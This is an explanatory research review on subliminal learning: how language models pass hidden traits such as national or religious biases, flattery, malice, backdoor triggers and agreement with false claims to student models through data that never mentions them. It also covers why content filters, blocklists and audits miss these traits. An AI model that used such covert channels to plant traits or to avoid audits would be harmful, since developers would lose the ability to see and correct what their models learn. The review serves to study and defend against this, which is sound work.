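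In 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported much wider transfer in *Phantom Transfer*. Instead of writing number lists, the teacher gave concise answers to open-ended requests. The researchers then filtered out explicit mentions of the teacher's bias, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom or for Catholicism. The remaining answers still passed the bias between model families, including from Gemma to GPT. The filters tested did not reliably remove the bias, even when given a description of it.

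Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for a trace of the topic in this kind of data. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each answer into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a public model that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Subtract the vector of an unbiased model's answer to the same question.
3. Average the differences over the whole dataset.
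4. List the 20 terms in a general vocabulary whose vectors lie closest to this average.

When the unbiased answers came from the same model as the teacher, a term related to the true bias appeared in the list for 97% of the datasets, and terms related to a wrong bias appeared 7% of the time. When the teacher was unknown and other models supplied the unbiased answers, the best figures were 57% for the true bias and 11% for a wrong one.

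The traces differed between teachers. For the UK bias, the closest words for GPT-4.1 included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum", while those for Gemma included "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub". The closest words often identified the kind of bias but not the exact one. For example, Ronald Reagan was confused with Joseph Stalin. The filters miss these traces because each answer contains little of the topic and the signal appears only in the average across answers.

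Selecting existing text can have a similar effect. Aden-Ali and colleagues start from pairs of answers in which people or models have preferred one answer to the other. They keep the pairs for which a biased system prompt most strengthens a teacher's preference for the chosen answer. The score of a pair is

w = [ ln p(chosen | s) − ln p(rejected | s) ] − [ ln p(chosen) − ln p(rejected) ]

where s is the biased prompt. If the first bracket is 2.5 and the second is 1.0, the score is 1.5. Hu and colleagues used this method to select 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 with a prompt that asks for flattery, and another 25,000 with a prompt that asks for malice. They then trained five models to prefer the chosen answers. Four of the five had a different base model from the teacher, and all of them showed more of the intended trait afterwards. The teacher had written none of the text for this purpose.

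In these cases, as in the number experiments, a student acquires a trait from data that never openly mentions it. But there is good reason to treat these cases as a different phenomenon. An unrelated public model can find the topic in the conversational data, whereas finding the animal in number lists took the gradients of the model that generated them. Ordinary text can also convey meaning through word choice and tone, and a model from any family has learned that "telly" and "bloke" are British.

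Transfer through ordinary text is also more robust to paraphrasing. Jürß and Liò cite work by Gisler, He and Qiu, who found that a bias survived faithful paraphrasing of the text, whereas paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses the effect in number lists. Jürß and Liò showed that the topic leaves a trace in the data, but they did not test whether removing the trace would stop the transfer.

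## How closely copying on unrelated inputs anticipates trait transfer

Researchers had for years trained models to copy classifiers using random noise, pictures of food and random words before anyone passed a preference for owls from one language model to another through lists of numbers. The table compares the eight cases to show how closely the earlier experiments anticipate the later ones. A student that copies a whole skill has to learn a function more or less from scratch, while one that copies a small change only has to learn how its teacher differs from their shared starting point.

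| Case | Source of the inputs | What the student sees of the teacher's output | Student's starting weights | What it copies | What makes transfer fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and unrelated datasets | Random pixels, house numbers, faces | Full class probabilities | Random | Whole skill | Stored statistics that do not suit noise; answers bunched in a few categories |
| Function matching | Food pictures, crops of one photograph | Full class probabilities | Random | Whole skill | Plain pictures, short training, hard labels with many categories |
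| Inversion | Images optimized through the teacher | Full class probabilities | Random | Whole skill | Teachers that store no statistics |
| Disagreement generators | Images from a network that seeks out the student's errors | Full class probabilities or raw scores | Random | Whole skill | Generator collapse, forgetting of earlier images |
| Nonsense text | Random words, Wikipedia | Class probabilities or the top answer | Public pretrained weights, often the teacher's own | Skill added to a pretrained model | No pretraining; unrelated premise and hypothesis |
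| Backdoors in image classifiers | Crops, generated images | Full class probabilities | Random | Whole skill, plus a hidden response | Clean photographs as inputs; some kinds of trigger |
| Auxiliary outputs | Random noise | A few unused outputs | The teacher's initial weights, or at least its output heads | The change that digit training made | A new random class head |
| Number lists | Requests to continue a list | Sampled numbers | The teacher's base model | Small change, such as a favorite animal | Usually a different base model; often shuffled numbers or paraphrased prompts |

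Both groups include noise inputs, so the inputs alone don't separate them. The students' starting weights and how much they had to copy separate them better. The image students started from random weights and had to learn everything, while the students in the last two rows started from their teachers' initial weights. The text classifiers fall in between, because their students had already learned English in pretraining.

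A shared starting point can make up for poor inputs. Suppose a base model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (2, −1), and further training turns it into a teacher with weights (2.3, −1). A student that starts from the base model and trains only on the input (1, 1) ends at (2.15, −0.85). On the input (1, 0), the base model outputs 2, the teacher 2.3 and this student 2.15, so the student has picked up half of the change. A student that starts at (0, 5) and trains on the same input ends at (−1.85, 3.15). It matches the teacher just as well on (1, 1), but it outputs −1.85 on (1, 0). It would also need to train on another input, such as (1, −1), to recover the teacher's weights.

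### Whether the content of the inputs matters

One reason to find trait transfer unsurprising is that the content of the transfer set already seemed not to matter. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* connects the owl result to a fashion, a decade earlier, for retraining image classifiers with noise. Madl writes in a research paper that using noise as a distillation channel "connects to data-free distillation", citing DeepInversion and Micaelli and Storkey's generator. Brockers and colleagues reject this connection, writing that researchers doing data-free distillation optimize the inputs to mimic the teacher's training data, whereas the inputs in subliminal learning are arbitrary noise.

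Brockers and colleagues' distinction holds for the two methods that Madl cites, since both use the teacher's gradient to design the images. The experiments with uniform noise, food pictures, a street photograph or random words are better precedents, because nobody optimized those inputs for the teacher and the objection therefore doesn't apply.

A student can learn something from almost any input, but the content of that input makes a large difference when the student is learning a whole skill. Unrelated photographs beat noise by a wide margin on all but the easiest tasks, and the real training images usually did best.

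With auxiliary outputs, the order reverses and noise works better than real digits. Li and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the teacher a hidden preference for cats, kept the fine-tuning procedure fixed and changed only the prompts that the teacher answered. Students named the cat 90.8% of the time with random-number prompts, 63.1% with gibberish and 34.3% with medical questions, compared with 3.2% for an unbiased model.

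Li and colleagues explain this with the kernel account used for the digit result, substituting medical text for structured images. A simpler possible explanation is that a request for arbitrary numbers has thousands of equally good answers, so a slight bias can change which one the teacher picks, whereas a medical question leaves the teacher less freedom. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because changing the prompts also changes the text the student trains on. It also covers only one animal and one model.

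*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which tests subliminal learning on seven new tasks, makes the strongest claim about content, that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait. The medical result partly fits this claim, since 34.3% is still ten times the rate of an unbiased model, but the effect was less than half as strong as with numbers. For backdoors, transfer could depend heavily on the content of the inputs. Crops of an unrelated picture transferred a watermark trigger almost completely, while clean photographs transferred very little of it.

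The earlier work showed that inspecting the inputs cannot rule out transfer. It gave no reason to expect lists of numbers to work better than ordinary prose for transfer, and for skills the evidence suggested that prose works better.

### Whether matching the teacher means inheriting everything

If a trait is part of the teacher's function, then by definition a student that matches the teacher on every input has the trait. The function-matching argument for trait transfer therefore depends on whether students in trait experiments match their teachers beyond a narrow set of inputs.

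Brockers and colleagues' best digit student comes closest. It was as accurate as its teacher on real digits, though the two networks may still have given different answers.

Language models trained on number lists seem to be much further from their teachers. In the comments on Cloud and colleagues' forum post, one reader described informally repeating the owl experiment with a single GPT-4.1 nano student. The student named the owl more often as its favorite animal, but also as its *least* favorite, in 1.05% of answers compared with under 0.0005% before training. It also answered "owl" more often when asked for any three-letter word. A teacher's love of owls would not lead it to name them as its least favorite animal, so the student may partly have become more likely to write the word, without acquiring the preference.

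In replies on the same page, the research team describes other gaps between teacher and student. A student trained on an owl teacher's numbers might also start to like other birds more. The team could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth at all.

Tang and colleagues found that similarly biased teachers can pass on very different amounts of their bias. They taught teachers to prefer bears by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents containing statements about bears. Moving these statements from the end of each document to the start left the teacher's preference about as strong but substantially reduced transfer. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the preference but reduced transfer. The measured strength of a teacher's trait therefore doesn't determine how much of it the student acquires, even when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities.

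A student can also acquire a trait when it is trained to match only a few dimensions of the teacher's hidden state. Li and colleagues trained fresh students to match the cat teacher's hidden state on a random selection of its 3,584 dimensions. With 500 dimensions, students named the cat about 88% of the time, close to the teacher's 90.1%. With two to five, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and with one the effect largely disappeared. A few dimensions could be enough if the student mainly learns a steering vector, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes, although other experiments found no steering vector in students of prompted teachers.

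A student can also match the teacher without inheriting its trait. Kitkana and Arora's digit students still matched the auxiliary outputs after the researchers removed the gradient component that improves digit classification, but their classification accuracy fell to chance. Matching the teacher on the transfer set is therefore not sufficient for inheriting a trait, and matching it in more than a few dimensions is not necessary.

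The one-step theorem might seem to rescue the argument, since it guarantees that imitation on any inputs does not move the student's weights against the teacher's change. A reader of the forum post objected that this is a weak guarantee. It allows the student to move at right angles to the teacher's change, and before the experiments a sensible guess would have been that training on unrelated outputs does almost exactly that. The team member who replied defended the theorem on three grounds:

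- Without it, one could reasonably expect that imitation on one kind of input might push the student away from the teacher on another kind. It was also not obvious that the answer would depend on the two models having similar weights.
- Ruling out half of the possible outcomes is informative in a system as complicated as a neural network.
- The proof contains a formula for the size of the effect, so further assumptions about the gradients would give stronger predictions.

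The same person nevertheless conceded that "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results". This is the most direct published answer to whether the effect could have been predicted from earlier theory, and it comes from someone with an interest in the theorem's success.

To test what the older literature would have predicted, the team member also asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whether a student that takes one step toward its teacher on some inputs could end up further from the teacher on others. Both said it could, which the team member counted as wrong under the theorem. The linear example shows that they are right in general. If the teacher's weights are (2, −1) and the student's are (0, 0), a small step on the input (1, 1) raises both of the student's weights. On the input (0, 1), the student's output then rises from 0 to a positive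 number, further from the teacher's output of −1.

As the team member also made clear, the theorem's guarantee covers only the loss that produced the teacher, not the teacher's other behavior. So even in the idealized case the theorem describes, a student does not inherit everything.

### Whether trait transfer is a different thing

There are good reasons to think the two groups of experiments are largely unrelated. Students trained on number lists learned from sampled tokens, in answers unrelated to the trait, and usually had to share the teacher's base model to acquire it. The image students mostly started from random weights, often with a different architecture from the teacher's, and they learned from probabilities over the same categories that the researchers later tested.

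Two published statements support this division. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues find only transfer through sampled tokens puzzling. In the forum discussion, a member of Cloud and colleagues' team notes that researchers can generally distill a skill into a model with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Traits, by contrast, did not pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, even though they share a tokenizer.

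Hadley and Gultepe relate subliminal learning to Hinton and colleagues' finding that students infer surprising things from a teacher's soft targets. If the links between traits and numbers are accidental, as they argue, a student can recover the trait only if its own weights contain the same links. A student can learn from soft targets for real categories without sharing such links.

Experiments that change one column of the table at a time show which of the differences matter.

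**Starting weights.** Madl taught a pretrained language model to favor one token, with the model's output layer frozen, and attached an extra output head with random weights. Students were trained to match only this head's outputs on noise. For all 16 random heads Madl tried, the student with the teacher's base model acquired more of the trait than a student with another base model. The effect was small, with the token's average probability at 0.048 for students with the teacher's base model and 0.016 for the others. The student with the other base model gained almost none of the trait even though it matched the extra outputs fairly well, reducing its loss by 87%, compared with 97% for the student with the teacher's base model.

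When students of the same teacher matched its ordinary next-token probabilities instead, the trait passed to both base models, at 0.53 and 0.63, even though Madl had excluded the favored token from the loss. The signal passed through tokens with output directions similar to the favored token's, and these similarities are much the same in separately trained models.

The starting weights therefore matter much more when the outputs have no meaning outside the teacher, as with a random output head or a choice among numbers. The first six cases in the table all used outputs with a shared meaning. This is probably the main reason their students could start from random weights, and also why those experiments gave little reason to expect trait transfer through number lists.

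The division isn't absolute. Tang and colleagues detected weak transfer through sampled numbers between models with different starting weights, and Brockers and colleagues needed only matching output heads for transfer. They also note that transfer across architectures worked in the original study only after the student had distilled from the teacher, so ordinary distillation can create the similarity that trait transfer requires.

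Sharing a base model does not guarantee transfer either. Tang and colleagues made teachers from versions of Pythia-160M saved at different stages of pretraining. Teachers made from early versions acquired a near-perfect animal preference but passed little of it to students that started from the same weights. Transfer rose sharply at later stages. The researchers also paired every teacher stage with every student stage. The product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close the two stages were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. The ability to pass on a trait and the ability to acquire one therefore develop separately during pretraining.

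**Full probabilities or hard labels.** Madl replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely token and kept the rest of the noise experiment the same. The favored token's probability in the student fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. But backdoors in language models transferred far better through full probabilities than through sampled text. Hard labels seem to weaken transfer more when the trait rarely affects the teacher's top choice on the transfer set, and a dormant backdoor almost never affects it.

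One reader of the forum post predicted, before anyone had tested it, that a student trained on unrelated outputs could become more inclined to do something it can already do, but could not learn a new fact, such as a made-up constant with hundreds of digits. The reader argued that fine-tuning shifts a model in some direction, and that unrelated outputs reveal that direction only approximately. A member of the research team agreed that a long password would probably not transfer.

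Later results from Dubiński and colleagues mostly support this. Training on sampled tokens improved a student's letter counting but did not teach it an unfamiliar numerical function. Training on the teacher's full probabilities taught the student part of that function, so the limit applies more to sampled tokens than to unrelated data in general.

These experiments are evidence against treating trait transfer as wholly separate from the copying of skills. The same student can behave like either group when a researcher changes the outputs it matches. But the earlier work on copying skills has no counterpart to the combination in the last row of the table, sampled tokens without any shared meaning. The nearest published comparison may be one from outside distillation, in which a member of Cloud and colleagues' team likens the patterns in the teacher's data to the watermarks that developers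 hide in a language model's text, which only someone with the right key can detect.

### What this means for filtering training data

Developers often have one model write training data for another and then remove the examples with objectionable content. Cloud and colleagues warn that such filtering may be insufficient "even in principle". The evidence that filtering fails is experimental. Their theorem doesn't cover filtered data, because it applies only to a student that trains on the teacher's complete output, as the forum replies acknowledge. Removing some of the answers changes the gradient and could in theory reverse its direction.

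If a trait transfers whatever the data contains, filtering the data by content can't stop it, and the only useful thing to know about the data is which model wrote it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* therefore proposes a remedy that acts on the student's weight changes instead of the data. Each task needs its own capabilities, so training on data for different tasks changes the weights in different ways, but the trait contributes nearly the same change every time.

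Suppose that four datasets from one teacher change the student by (3, 1), (−3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where the first number measures the change in skill and the second the change in the trait. The average is (0, 1), which contains only the trait. A developer can find this common component without knowing what the trait is. But the average would presumably also include any desirable habit the student learns from every dataset, such as a polite tone, so someone still has to decide whether to remove what the method finds.

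On the function-matching view, a filter hides only a few points of the teacher's function. Madl's experiments show that filtering can achieve little when students train on full probabilities. In one, Madl excluded the name of a company or news outlet from the loss, and the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. In another, Madl used a public blocklist of 403 offensive terms, 55 of which were single tokens. Five toxic tokens on the list still became between 1,000 and 100,000 times more likely in the student. Each had about 40 neighbors with similar output directions, and the blocklist covered at most five of those neighbors.

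These traits are easy to find in the finished student because the favored token stands out. A scan of the whole vocabulary ranked it among the five most suspicious tokens for all 32 students in each of two model families, and a small edit to the output layer then removed the preference. Behaviors are harder to detect. Madl distilled a teacher that agreed with false claims, excluding words of agreement and correction from the loss. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it reliably. For such cases, Madl recommends controlling the choice of teacher and training data.

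If trait transfer is a separate phenomenon that requires a shared base model, the remedy is to take training data from a model with a different base. This should help most with number lists and similar data, where the signal has little effect on models with a different base. It helps less when students train on full probabilities. In 13 of the 30 pairs of different models that Tang and colleagues tested this way, the teacher passed on more of its preference for bears than a teacher made from the student's own base model did. It also doesn't reliably protect students trained on ordinary prose, which has carried biases between model families.

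Rewriting the data does not reliably prevent trait transfer either. Madl reports that an effect of up to 19 points survived paraphrasing in Gisler and colleagues' work. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that traits can transfer through text with a contradictory meaning.

A developer could also inspect the data with the model that will train on it. Hadley and Gultepe found that when a steering vector created the teacher's bias, the original model's average gradient on the teacher's numbers was correlated with that vector, but its activations on the same numbers were not. The gradient check tests what the data would do to a particular student, which a developer cannot judge by reading the data. So far the check works only for steered teachers, and a developer who knows nothing about the trait would still have to work out which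 direction to look for.
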